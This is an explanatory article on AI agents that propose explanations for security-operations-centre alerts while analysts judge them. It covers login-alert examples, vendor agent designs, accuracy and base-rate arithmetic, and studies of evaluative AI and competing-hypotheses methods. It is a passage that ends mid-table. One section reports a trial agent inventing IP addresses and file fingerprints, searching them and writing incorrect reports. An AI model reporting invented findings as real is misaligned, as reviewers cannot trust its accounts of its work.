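# Investigations in which AI proposes explanations and analysts judge them: how they work, how well they work, and who should decide

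## How an investigation with an AI assistant proceeds

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and investigates warnings. Large companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure run their own SOCs or pay an outside firm, according to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 people who do this work. Analysts work from telemetry, the records that computers keep of logins, commands, network traffic and emails. Detection software raises an alert when those records match a suspicious pattern. AI agents, language models that can use tools such as log searches over several steps, now do part of the work that follows an alert and often propose an explanation for it.

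Junior analysts usually review an alert first, a step known as triage. They either dismiss it as harmless, which normally ends the matter, or escalate it to more experienced colleagues. A needless escalation takes up some of those colleagues' time, but a wrong dismissal can do far more harm, as Kersten, Beelen and colleagues point out in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, because senior analysts see only what the juniors pass on, and the attack may go on for a long time before anyone notices it.

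Most alerts are harmless. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at an American supercomputing centre with a nine-member SOC. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of alerts related to successful attacks, and at least 27% came from failed ones. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, a rule might flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it. Recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organisation, which is a large part of why triage has been so hard to automate. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

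Few teams can investigate every alert. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Crogl, which sells AI for investigating alerts, sponsored the survey.

### One suspicious login

Suppose an accountant in Toronto logs in to her email at 9:00, and at 9:10 someone logs in to the same account from Portugal. The accountant is invented, but the rules and checks that follow are real. Elastic's detection rule *Microsoft 365 Portal Logins from Impossible Travel Locations* would catch this. Every five minutes, it searches the last fifteen minutes of records for successful logins to the same account from two different countries. Microsoft's own detection is more selective, leaving out internet addresses that belong to cloud providers or virtual private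 networks (VPNs, which route a person's traffic through a server somewhere else), since these don't reveal where the person is. It also avoids raising alerts for logins from neighbouring countries.

After the alert arrives, the AI lists hypotheses, or possible explanations of the evidence. A thief may have the accountant's password. She may be in Lisbon herself while a computer she left running in Toronto keeps logging in. She may be at her desk, using a VPN with an exit server in Portugal. Or the database that matches internet addresses to places may be wrong.

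The assistant then searches for evidence. Microsoft's *How To* guide to risky logins tells investigators to compare the login with the user's past activity: the application, device, location and internet address. A result is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. Suppose one in 50 alerts of this kind is a theft, so the odds of theft start at 1 to 49. A search shows that the Portuguese login came from a phone the account has never used before. If that is true of 90% of thefts but only 10% of innocent cases, the finding multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 49, which is a probability of about 16%. Next, the assistant finds a conference in Lisbon on the accountant's calendar. If a search would find such an entry in 1% of thefts but 30% of innocent cases, the odds are divided by 30 and the probability of theft drops to about 0.6%.

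Those figures are made up, and the calculation treats the two findings as independent. Real agents generally reason less precisely, but the same logic applies to them. It also means that finding no sign of theft makes theft less likely only if the search would probably have found signs had a theft occurred. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that agents often miss this point.

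Continuing to consider several hypotheses over dozens of searches is harder than listing them. In May 2025, engineers at the messaging company Slack began with a prototype that used a single 300-word prompt. According to Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*, the results were sometimes excellent, but the prototype sometimes jumped to a convenient conclusion. The engineers then divided the job among several agents. A "Director" asks questions, four "Experts" search different kinds of data for answers, and a "Critic" checks the Experts' findings against the records they cite. The Director keeps a journal of hypotheses, findings and open questions that the other agents can read.

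Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* prints an edited journal from one false alarm, which concerned code apparently loading into the core of a developer's operating system. The alert came at 09:31. By 09:34 the journal recorded that the rule had matched some letters in a file name and that nothing had loaded. A preliminary "false positive" followed at 09:35. The system then checked this first plausible answer before settling on a final one, which the prototype did not do. Half a minute after the preliminary entry, the journal listed what still needed checking. An Expert then retrieved 6,046 events, and the Director closed the question at 09:41.

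Dropzone AI's *Investigation Reference 78456* describes a real travel alert. A manager's account logged in from Louisiana and then, within ten minutes, tried to log in from two IP addresses in Denver. Dropzone AI sells an agent that investigates alerts, and the agent found that both Denver addresses belonged to the mobile carrier Verizon. The manager had used one of them nine times in the previous 30 days; the other was new. Both attempts came from the manager's usual phone, and the calendar listed meetings at a Denver hotel that day. The agent closed the alert as harmless within minutes, with no person involved.

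The conclusion was probably right, but it left one login unexplained. All of that evidence puts the manager in Denver, so the Louisiana login is the odd one out, and the published account describes no check of the Louisiana address. A careful analyst would have asked about it, although there is a likely innocent explanation. The manager often connected through CenturyLink, a carrier with its headquarters in Monroe, Louisiana, where the login appeared to come from, and location databases often give a carrier's registered address instead of the customer's.

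For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI "companion" for the security operations center (SOC) of a large university and watched analysts use it on live cases. The companion reads the alert, searches the logs, looks up who owns the device and drafts a report, showing every search and raw result. It can't change anything in the university's systems. The analyst can then question the draft, add missing context, open a branch to explore another reading of the evidence, or rewrite the companion's instructions and rerun the whole investigation.

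Analysts used these powers sparingly. Across 108 cases between late April and July 2026, they demanded more evidence in six, added context in three and asked for a wider search in two, though they started again from scratch in 14. The drafts may have been good, or the analysts may have settled quickly, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts. The analysts were also experienced and chose which cases to bring.

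Sometimes the analyst knows something that no search would find. The companion marked 40 of the 108 cases as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a connection to a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such connections might be alarming at a bank, but the analysts knew that university students set them up all the time. The companion did not have the local base rate, the share of cases of a given kind that are truly malicious.

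In the accountant's case, the decisive step may be to phone her. Microsoft's guide warns against relying on email or chat for this, because a thief may control those too. The analyst then records one of Microsoft's three final classifications. "Compromised" keeps the account marked as risky until someone secures it. "Safe" marks the alert as a mistake, so that the software stops treating similar logins as risky. "Dismiss" is for activity that was rightly flagged but harmless, such as a planned security test, and leaves the detection unchanged. Wrongly choosing "safe" could therefore train the software to ignore the thief's next login.

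### Who proposes and who tests

In the investigations described so far, the AI proposes explanations and a person, if anyone, judges them. Much of what vendors now sell works this way. *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) describes one example, a preview from November 2026 of AI "workers" that investigate alerts and propose responses with supporting evidence. The roles can also be reversed, so that an analyst starts with a hunch and the AI looks for records that would support or contradict it.

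On 31 March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an investigation agent for OpenSearch, a service for searching logs (*Amazon OpenSearch Service introduces agentic AI for log analytics*, 2026). After a few minutes, the agent shows the user a primary hypothesis, with a confidence level and evidence, and less likely alternatives (AWS, *Investigation Agent in Amazon OpenSearch Service*). The user can click "Accept" or "Rule out", or choose an alternative as the final conclusion. The user can also click "Reinvestigate" to edit the goal or the time range and run the search again.

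The user can also propose a hypothesis by typing it into the goal before the search begins. AWS's *Agentic AI for observability and troubleshooting with Amazon OpenSearch Service* describes a search in which one language model plans the steps and another carries them out. After each step, the planning model may add, drop or change later steps based on the result. In AWS's example, the agent explains slow payments with a log entry showing that large sums were waiting for a fraud check. The user finds this explanation reasonable, given past experience, and accepts it.

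AWS built the tool mainly for engineers who trace faults. In that work, the user's sense of what is reasonable is a fairly good guide, because nobody is deliberately disguising the fault. In security work, an attacker tries to pass as a legitimate user, such as an accountant, so a hypothesis may fit everything on the screen because the attacker arranged the evidence that way.

An analyst may accept a plausible but false explanation from the AI, and an AI asked to test the analyst's hunch may stop once it finds supporting evidence. A fair test of "she's in Lisbon" must also look for evidence that she isn't, such as a record of her badge opening the office door in Toronto that morning. Users who choose "Reinvestigate" can carry the old hypotheses and findings into the new search, which saves work but may also carry over the old mistake. Slack restricts what its agents pass to one another partly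 because sharing too much encourages confirmation bias.

### Measuring whether the verdicts are right

Any claim that an AI tool is accurate depends on what share of the cases were malicious. For example, 20 of 1,000 alerts might be malicious, a base rate of 2%. A tool might flag 90% of the malicious alerts and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
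| Tool flags the alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Tool dismisses the alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious cases that the tool flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The two it misses are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. The other 49 are false positives, so despite the tool's high recall, nearly three in four of the flagged cases an analyst reviews will not be malicious.

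Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 94.9% for this tool. A tool that dismissed every alert would score 98% and catch no attacks at all. Tsegai and colleagues give the same warning about workload: dismissing everything sends no alerts to analysts, which looks wonderfully efficient until someone counts the missed attacks. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

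F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is about 0.41 here, and zero for the tool that dismisses everything. A weakness of F1 is that it weighs precision and recall equally, when few SOCs would consider a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation equally bad.

Low precision comes mostly from how rare real attacks are. At the 0.01% base rate that Yang and colleagues measured, the same tool's precision falls from 27% to about 0.2%, or one real attack in roughly 550 flagged alerts. For even half its flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about one harmless alert in 11,000. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, trace this point to the researcher Stefan Axelsson and consider the problem a main cause of analysts' exhaustion with alerts two decades later. Precision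 and F1 scores also depend on the base rate, so they don't transfer well to settings where it differs. In the test set that Tsegai and colleagues built, 225 of 1,247 alerts were malicious, a base rate of 18%. A tool with the same recall and false alarm rate would score much lower on both measures in a real SOC.

One attack can set off many alerts, so missing two malicious alerts in 20 may mean missing two attacks or none. After an intruder took over a database server at the supercomputing centre in November 2021, Yang and colleagues counted 1,069 alerts of a single type from that machine.

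Somebody still has to decide who looks at the 67 flagged alerts in the table and whether anyone looks at the other 933. There are three main views on how to divide the work. In the most common arrangement, the AI investigates and proposes a verdict, and the analyst accepts or rejects it. Others would have the AI supply evidence without a verdict, so that analysts make up their minds before an answer can sway them. Still others would let the AI settle certain cases alone, as Dropzone AI's agent did with the Denver login, and have people handle the rest.

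## The case for letting the AI investigate while the analyst decides

Supporters of this arrangement treat searching and judging as separate jobs. An AI agent can gather the records on every alert, which no team of people has time to do, and the analyst who reads the result knows things about the organisation that the agent doesn't. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) argues that what an attacker did is often fairly obvious once an analyst has the relevant records, but that finding those records among everything else overwhelms people.

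The argument depends on four claims, each partly true: there are too many alerts for people to examine, people investigate them unevenly, AI would run the same searches on all of them, and analysts still have something to add at the end.

### Too many alerts

In TechSpective's survey, the average organisation left 63% of its alerts uninvestigated. Even a mediocre investigation of those would probably be better than none.

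Attackers are also getting faster. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is seeing a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks across sectors, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency dates the rise from September 2026. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for authorised tests of an organisation's defences. These frameworks work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run. The NCSC warns that organisations without good discipline could be "overwhelmed by the volume, intensity and duration" of the attacks (quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, Whitehouse, 2026).

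But more attacks don't necessarily mean more alerts that need a person. Martin gives no figure for the rise and says the activity is noisy, so defenders can detect it easily for now. Standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC has seen, so an organisation facing many such attacks might gain more from taking those precautions than from investigating each attempt. Better detection rules might reduce the number of alerts further, since about half of those that Yang and colleagues studied were benign triggers. Counts of alerts from the same SOCs before and after September, and before and after they tuned their rules, would show how much of the volume is unavoidable.

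If the volume of alerts really is unavoidable, it may also justify letting the AI close some cases itself. Suppose an analyst has to approve every verdict and spends one minute on each. At 4,330 alerts a day, that takes 72 hours, or nine eight-hour shifts with no breaks. At five minutes each, it takes 45 shifts. Unless the organisation hires a great many people, its analysts will end up approving verdicts with barely any review.

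Supporters can reply that the AI isn't ready. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned that autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on, Martin reports. But his warning covers much more than closing alerts, and it may soon be out of date. The most important figure here is how quickly reviewers' errors rise as they spend less time on each case.

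### Uneven investigations

Kersten and colleagues watched five junior analysts think aloud as they investigated alerts at a commercial SOC that monitors a European university and many smaller businesses. The analysts were interns from master's programmes in cybersecurity, with about three months' experience. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers replayed the network traffic of ten attacks into the SOC's sensors. They mixed the resulting 22 alerts with 178 harmless ones from the live network. Two analysts investigated each alert, making 400 investigations in total.

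The researchers recorded whether each investigation drew on four kinds of information:

- what the detection rule looks for, and whether it matters for this customer
- other alerts, including earlier ones from the same rule
- what the computer inside the network was doing
- evidence about the attack itself, such as whether the outside address is known to be malicious

Analysts looked at what the computer was doing in nearly all investigations (97%), but considered the rule in only 53%, other alerts in 48% and evidence of the attack in 58%. They often remarked that an alert was common, but only one analyst searched the records to see how often it had appeared before. Their methods also differed widely. One analyst opened the wrong log, then went back and forth between logs and checks on internet addresses eight times in a single investigation.

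These gaps probably lead to mistakes, although the study measured what analysts looked at, not whether their verdicts were right. Kersten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which the odds of classifying an alert correctly were 167% higher when analysts worked through all four kinds of information in order. That increase would take an analyst who is otherwise right 70% of the time to about 86%.

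About a year later, the researchers gave a support tool to four other interns at the same SOC and had them investigate 18 of the original alerts, for 36 investigations in all. Every investigation covered what the detection rule looks for, and 89% covered other alerts. On the attack alerts, the median number of actions was 5.5, compared with eight in the first study. The researchers conclude from this that the analysts were faster, but they didn't time them, and four people are too few to rule out that this group was more skilled.

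The tool contained no AI, which is awkward for supporters of AI investigation. It was a panel with a tab for each kind of information, boxes to tick, and ready-made searches that the analyst ran with a click. If a checklist can fix most of the unevenness, then unevenness is a reason to use checklists, and the analyst can keep investigating.

Some of the gaps were also sensible shortcuts. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, analysts cited a "404" error as a reason to dismiss the alert. The error meant the suspicious web page didn't exist, so it no longer mattered whether the site was malicious. Analysts with the tool sometimes kept looking after they had enough evidence. A fair comparison would give the same alerts, with known answers, to some analysts with a checklist and others with an AI investigator, and count the attacks each group dismissed.

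### The same searches every time

An agent can check the history of the day's fortieth suspicious login alert as thoroughly as that of the first. It can also read far more than a person would, as one of Slack's agents did when investigating a single false alarm.

An agent can do this, but it may not. Albanese and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may produce different outputs from identical inputs, and they suggest that analysts treat it as a colleague whose reasoning needs checking. This advice is reasonable, but it gives up some of the promised consistency. An ordinary script would run the same searches every time. A language model is useful because it can choose the next search based on the last result, but this freedom also makes its investigations vary. A designer can get some consistency and some flexibility by having ordinary code run a fixed set of searches before the agent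 starts.

Perfect consistency would have its own drawback. Five analysts with different habits overlook different things, so one may catch what another missed. If an agent never checks badge records, it will miss every theft that only those records would reveal, and an attacker who learns this can exploit it. Running an agent many times on the same cases would show how much its searches and verdicts vary. Finding what it consistently overlooks would require a set of cases in which the decisive evidence is in a different kind of record each time.

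### What the logs leave out

The accountant's colleagues may know that she is in Lisbon even if she never put the trip on her calendar. An analyst may know that last night's burst of administrator logins was a planned move to a new server. Albanese and colleagues emphasise tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but haven't put into words. They build on more than a decade of fieldwork in SOCs. Because analysts struggled to explain much of what they knew, the researchers doing that fieldwork took jobs there and learned the work as apprentices.

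Some of this knowledge is missing from the logs only because nobody has connected the right system. Dropzone AI's agent, for instance, could read the manager's calendar. As organisations give agents access to travel bookings and schedules of planned changes, analysts will have less to add.

A bigger problem is that knowledge and assumption can look the same. An intern in the study by Kersten and colleagues said, "We have another SSH brute force, which happens quite often". (An SSH brute force is an attempt to get into a computer remotely by guessing passwords.) Supporters of this arrangement criticize analysts for relying on assumptions but also praise them for knowing what is normal, and the intern's remark could be an example of either. A SOC could start to separate knowledge from assumption by recording, each time an analyst overrules the AI, the fact that decided it. Someone could later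 check whether that fact was true and whether any record contained it.

Local knowledge also helps only if something prompts the analyst to use it. An analyst who investigates from scratch runs into odd entries and dead ends, any of which may bring something to mind. A reviewer sees mainly what the AI chose to include. Dropzone AI's account of the Denver login reads well, and a reviewer who asked only whether it was plausible would approve it without wondering about Louisiana.

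Reviewing a finished account may therefore be shallower than building one, which would undermine the arrangement even if the AI searched well. Albanese and colleagues write that analysts "do not blindly trust the output of the AI agent", but this is a hope about how analysts will behave, and they also list excessive trust as an unsolved problem. But reviewers come to the case fresh and can spend their time on the doubtful step instead of on collecting records. An experiment could settle much of this by planting errors in some of the AI's accounts and randomly assigning analysts to review the accounts or to investigate the same cases themselves.

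### A first draft for bank investigators

American banks could divide the work in a similar way. A bank that detects possible money laundering generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The report must include a narrative of who did what, when, where and how. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, estimates that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes, according to Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) in *Co-Investigator AI*. They built a system to write the first draft.

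The system first summarises the alert and the account's records, and masks personal details before sending anything to an outside language model. Statistical models then estimate which crimes the activity resembles, such as a romance scam or the exploitation of an elderly customer. Based on these estimates, a planning agent starts specialist agents, which look for warning signs such as a sudden increase in payments or activity in an unexpected place. Another agent searches news reports and sanctions lists. A writing agent turns the findings into a draft, and a checking agent compares its amounts, dates and names with the original data. Finally, the investigator edits the draft, and the system uses the corrections in later drafts.

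Naik and colleagues say they avoided an "approve-and-go" design. They want investigators to revise the draft, which may partly address the worry about shallow review, since it is harder to rewrite a paragraph without thinking than to approve one. But a suspicious activity report sets out grounds for suspicion, so an investigator busy improving one may not ask whether the customer has an innocent explanation.

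Checking the AI's drafts can also use up the time they save. The researchers first tried giving raw case data to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. On complicated cases, the models invented transactions and conversations, even when told not to add anything, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. Those models are now old, and the extra agents are partly meant to prevent such errors.

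Naik and colleagues report that their full system saves investigators around 61% of their time. They derived this figure from ratings rather than measured times. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the system's efficiency gains from 1 to 5, and the researchers divided the average, 3.06, by five. That average is close to the scale's midpoint of 3, and by the same arithmetic the lowest possible rating would have counted as a 20% saving. The investigators rated some parts of the system higher, giving its detection of unusual locations a 5. Finding out how much time the system saves would require timing similar cases done with and without a draft.

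### An apprentice in the SOC

Albanese and colleagues want the AI to learn what analysts know. In their proposal, an analyst gives the agent small tasks during a real investigation, such as looking for signs of misuse in a log, and corrects the results in plain language. The system records these conversations, while a researcher trained in anthropology sits in the SOC and notes what the analyst takes for granted and never types. The team uses the conversations and notes to improve the agent by rewriting its instructions, retraining it or giving it documents to consult. Because SOC data is sensitive, the agent would run on the organisation's own computers.

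For a first trial, the researchers worked as junior analysts in a university SOC. They built an agent on an openly available model with about 20 billion parameters, which is small by late-2026 standards. The agent could search the SOC's logs and look up suspicious addresses and files in VirusTotal, a public threat database. The researchers ran it on ten real alerts and also investigated each one by hand.

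The agent found relevant information about threats in eight of the ten cases. In the other two, it made up details such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, sent them to its search tools and wrote incorrect reports based on the results. Such errors are particularly troublesome for a reviewer because the searches are real and only the details searched for are invented. The researchers could trace this because they logged every search. Ten cases are too few to show how common the problem is, because eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

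The agent in the trial did not yet learn from corrections, which is the most interesting part of the proposal. It is uncertain whether it would learn the right things. Albanese and colleagues note that an agent taught by analysts may pick up and amplify their biases. It might, for example, learn the interns' habit of dismissing familiar alerts from memory. The researchers suggest measuring progress by counting how many exchanges an analyst needs before the agent produces something useful. A falling count could mean that the agent is improving, but the count might also be low because the agent has learned to dismiss whatever its analysts dismiss.

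## The case for giving analysts evidence without a verdict

An analyst who first reads an AI's verdict, such as "probably harmless", has an answer to agree with before looking at the logs. People who see the verdict first sometimes miss the AI's errors, so some researchers think the AI should show only the evidence.

The best-known version of this idea is "evaluative AI". *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces it through two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you name, but she never gives an answer. When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 listeners preferred Bluster, but their preference doesn't show that Prudence would help them more.

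Miller thinks most AI assistants are Blusters, and has two complaints about them. People struggle to judge how far to trust a recommendation, so some ignore good ones and others follow bad ones. Bluster also controls the conversation. If you disagree, Bluster can explain why your idea is wrong but won't tell you what evidence supports it.

The proposal rests on an account of how people explain surprising events. The philosopher Charles Peirce described this process as thinking of possible explanations, looking for evidence that makes each more or less plausible, and settling on one, at least for now. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found that experts use intuition to reach a few likely explanations and then test them one at a time. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those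 who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

In the case of the Toronto accountant, an evaluative assistant would let the analyst pick "travelling" from a list and see the calendar entry as evidence for it and the 9:00 login from Toronto as evidence against it. The analyst could then pick "stolen password" and see the same records sorted differently. The assistant would not report that the accountant is probably travelling. This layout might have helped with the Denver login that Dropzone AI's agent closed, because the login from Louisiana would have had an obvious place in the column for evidence against the innocent explanation.

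However, it is hard to leave out the verdict completely. Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that starts with seven possible diagnoses, highlights the three most likely, and lists evidence for and against each. Narrowing seven to three is already a judgement. A doctor can accept that, but in a SOC the choice is often between theft and several harmless explanations. An assistant that drops theft from the list has more or less dismissed the alert.

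Miller says evaluative AI suits decisions with medium or high stakes that come up rarely enough for people to explore the options, and that recommendations may work better for "making decisions at scale". Triage at a SOC with thousands of alerts a day is decision-making at scale, so by Miller's criteria evaluative AI is much better suited to the cases junior analysts escalate than to the alerts they first triage.

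### A method from the CIA

Miller's proposal closely resembles a method that intelligence agencies have taught for years. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, worried that analysts collect support for a favourite explanation and overlook the alternatives. His remedy, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), uses a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. For the accountant, it might look like this:

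| Evidence | Stolen password | Travelling | Using a VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login from Portugal | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Phone the account has never used | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Her badge opened the Toronto office that morning | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The analyst first sets aside evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, including the login from Portugal that raised the alert. Next, the analyst counts only the inconsistent marks, and the hypothesis with the fewest is the most likely. Here theft has none, the VPN has one and travel has two. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one doubtful item and lists future events that would confirm or undermine it.

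The table also shows a weakness in the method. It ranks theft first without accounting for how rare theft is or how often people buy new phones.

The American and British governments have recommended ACH in handbooks for analysts, with little evidence that it works. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half took a half-day course in ACH and used it on a made-up problem, while the other half worked on the problem however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's people. They also had 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and the share of each tribe that each fact described. The right answer was the Conda tribe,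 with a probability of 46%.

Of the analysts who used ACH, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the others. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Only 12% of the ACH group used the tribes' sizes at all, compared with 52% of the other group. The sizes mattered because the 12 facts alone support the smallest tribe, the Acanda, about as strongly as they support the Conda. The Conda are the more likely answer because they are six times as numerous.

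The result is disappointing for ACH but doesn't show that the method is useless. With so few analysts, the true difference between the groups could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. Most of the ACH group also departed from the method. Heuer advised relying solely on inconsistent evidence, but only five of the 25 did so, and 19 added up consistent and inconsistent evidence. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 16 drew a table unprompted, so the two groups worked more alike than the design intended. ACH did improve some habits. Twenty analysts who used it considered which evidence distinguished between the hypotheses, compared with eight of the others, and 15 checked how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one.

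Other tests give ACH little more support. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of analysis. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports a later experiment that found no support for the claim that ACH improves judgements of probability.

These failures wouldn't necessarily occur with evaluative AI, because software could do the parts that people did badly. Only one analyst in the ACH group scored the evidence consistently from one item to the next, and nine reached final conclusions that didn't match their own tables. A program would make neither mistake and could also include the base rates.

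### Adding up the evidence

To do this, a program needs a number for how strongly each finding supports a hypothesis. One such number is the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h*, it is:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence given *h*) ÷ P(evidence given not *h*) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the evidence makes no difference. Logarithms turn the multiplication of odds in the accountant's case into addition, so the program adds the weight of each finding to the logarithm of the prior odds to get the logarithm of the new odds.

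Consider another login alert, of a kind where the odds of theft are 1 to 50. The login came from an unusual country, which is 12 times likelier if someone has stolen the account. But it also came from a device the system recognises, which is nine times likelier if the login is harmless. In logarithms to base 10:

| | Odds or ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of theft before the search | 1 to 50 | −1.70 |
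| Unusual country | 12 | +1.08 |
| Recognised device | 1/9 | −0.95 |
| Odds of theft after the search | 1 to 37.5 | −1.57 |

Odds of 1 to 37.5 are a probability of about 2.6%. The two findings nearly cancel out, so theft is only slightly more likely than before.

Displaying the evidence alone can mislead analysts. An analyst who saw only the two weights, +1.08 and −0.95, would see that the evidence leans towards theft and, if they started from even odds, would put the probability of theft at 57%, about 22 times too high. An evidence panel therefore needs to show the base rate as prominently as the findings. Otherwise it will encourage analysts to ignore the base rate, as most of Dhami and colleagues' ACH group did.

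The example also illustrates one of the better arguments for withholding a verdict, which is that whether to dismiss an alert depends on costs as well as probability. At 2.6%, theft is unlikely, and an AI that had to choose would probably say "harmless". But a further check is worth making if a missed theft would cost more than 37.5 times as much as a needless check. A call to the account's owner takes a few minutes and a stolen account can cost a company a great deal, so the analyst should probably call. An AI that says "harmless" hides the fact that somebody has already decided how much risk is acceptable. It could avoid this by reporting a probability, though people might treat that as a verdict too.

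Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Among both thefts and harmless logins, a recognised device must be equally likely whether or not the country is unusual. That is doubtful for harmless logins, since people who travel take their phones and laptops with them. If the findings are dependent in this way, together they favour a harmless explanation more than the sum suggests.

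Counting the same fact more than once is more dangerous. An unusual country, an unusual internet address and an unusual network provider may all reflect the single fact that the login came from Portugal. If the program treated them as three separate findings, each 12 times more likely under theft, the probability of theft would rise from 2.6% to 79%. An analyst looking at three tall bars on a screen could easily make the same mistake without doing any arithmetic.

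Most SOCs would find these ratios hard to calculate. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) calculated its ratios from 1,920 houses with known prices. Few SOCs have nearly that many confirmed thefts, and thieves change their methods. The figure of 12 would also differ between companies, because it depends on how often innocent employees log in from abroad. The paper's formula lets users correct for some of this by multiplying each weight by its importance. A doctor who knows that dense hair has nothing to do with skin cancer can set its weight to zero, and an analyst whose company has just opened an office in Lisbon could do the same for logins from Portugal.

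### House prices and incomes

Le and colleagues used those houses, from Ames, Iowa, to compare evidence with recommendations. They asked 302 people, recruited online, to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's answer and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw those weights without the answer, and a third saw the weights for all three price levels, also without the answer.

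People who saw the evidence for every price did best. Their average Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities people give and the truth (lower is better), was 0.27, against 0.29 for those who saw a recommendation. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the recommendation group. But they also disagreed with it slightly more often when it was right, 24% of the time compared with 18%. The three groups took about the same amount of time.

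The group that saw weights for a hidden answer made the worst use of the AI, giving a different answer in 41% of the cases where the AI was right. In a follow-up study, many people ignored the weights when they didn't know which price these referred to. Analysts who get evidence without a verdict apparently need to see which possible answer the evidence bears on, with the alternatives side by side.

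But Le and colleagues chose the 12 houses so that the AI would be wrong about six of them, which makes over-reliance unusually harmful. By their figures, replacing the recommendation with evidence stopped people from following the AI in about 21 of every 100 cases in which it was wrong, and led them to depart from it in about seven of every 100 in which it was right. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, these effects would balance when it was right about 76% of the time. With an AI more accurate than that, people would probably get more answers right by seeing the recommendation. Even this estimate overstates the benefit of showing evidence instead, since a person who avoids the AI's wrong price may choose the other wrong price.

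A SOC might still accept more errors overall in exchange for fewer missed attacks. But this would only work if the evidence pointed to the attack when the AI's verdict didn't. For one of the Ames houses, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and much of it counted strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the price was high. An attacker can deliberately create the kind of misleading evidence that arose by chance for this house.

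It also points to a problem with the whole approach. The weights come from the same model as the recommendation, so anyone who adds them up will usually arrive at the model's answer. If people do this, hiding the recommendation mostly adds a step of arithmetic. Evidence can protect them from the model's mistakes only if they add something of their own, such as knowledge of Ames or a reason to distrust one of the weights.

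*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported less encouraging results. In the experiment, 375 participants in Germany estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each person, such as age and whether the person ate meat, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI was a simple statistical model that was right about 75% of the time. Unlike Le and colleagues, Kornowicz included a group with no AI, and made one group click a button to see the evidence for or against a high income.

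| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

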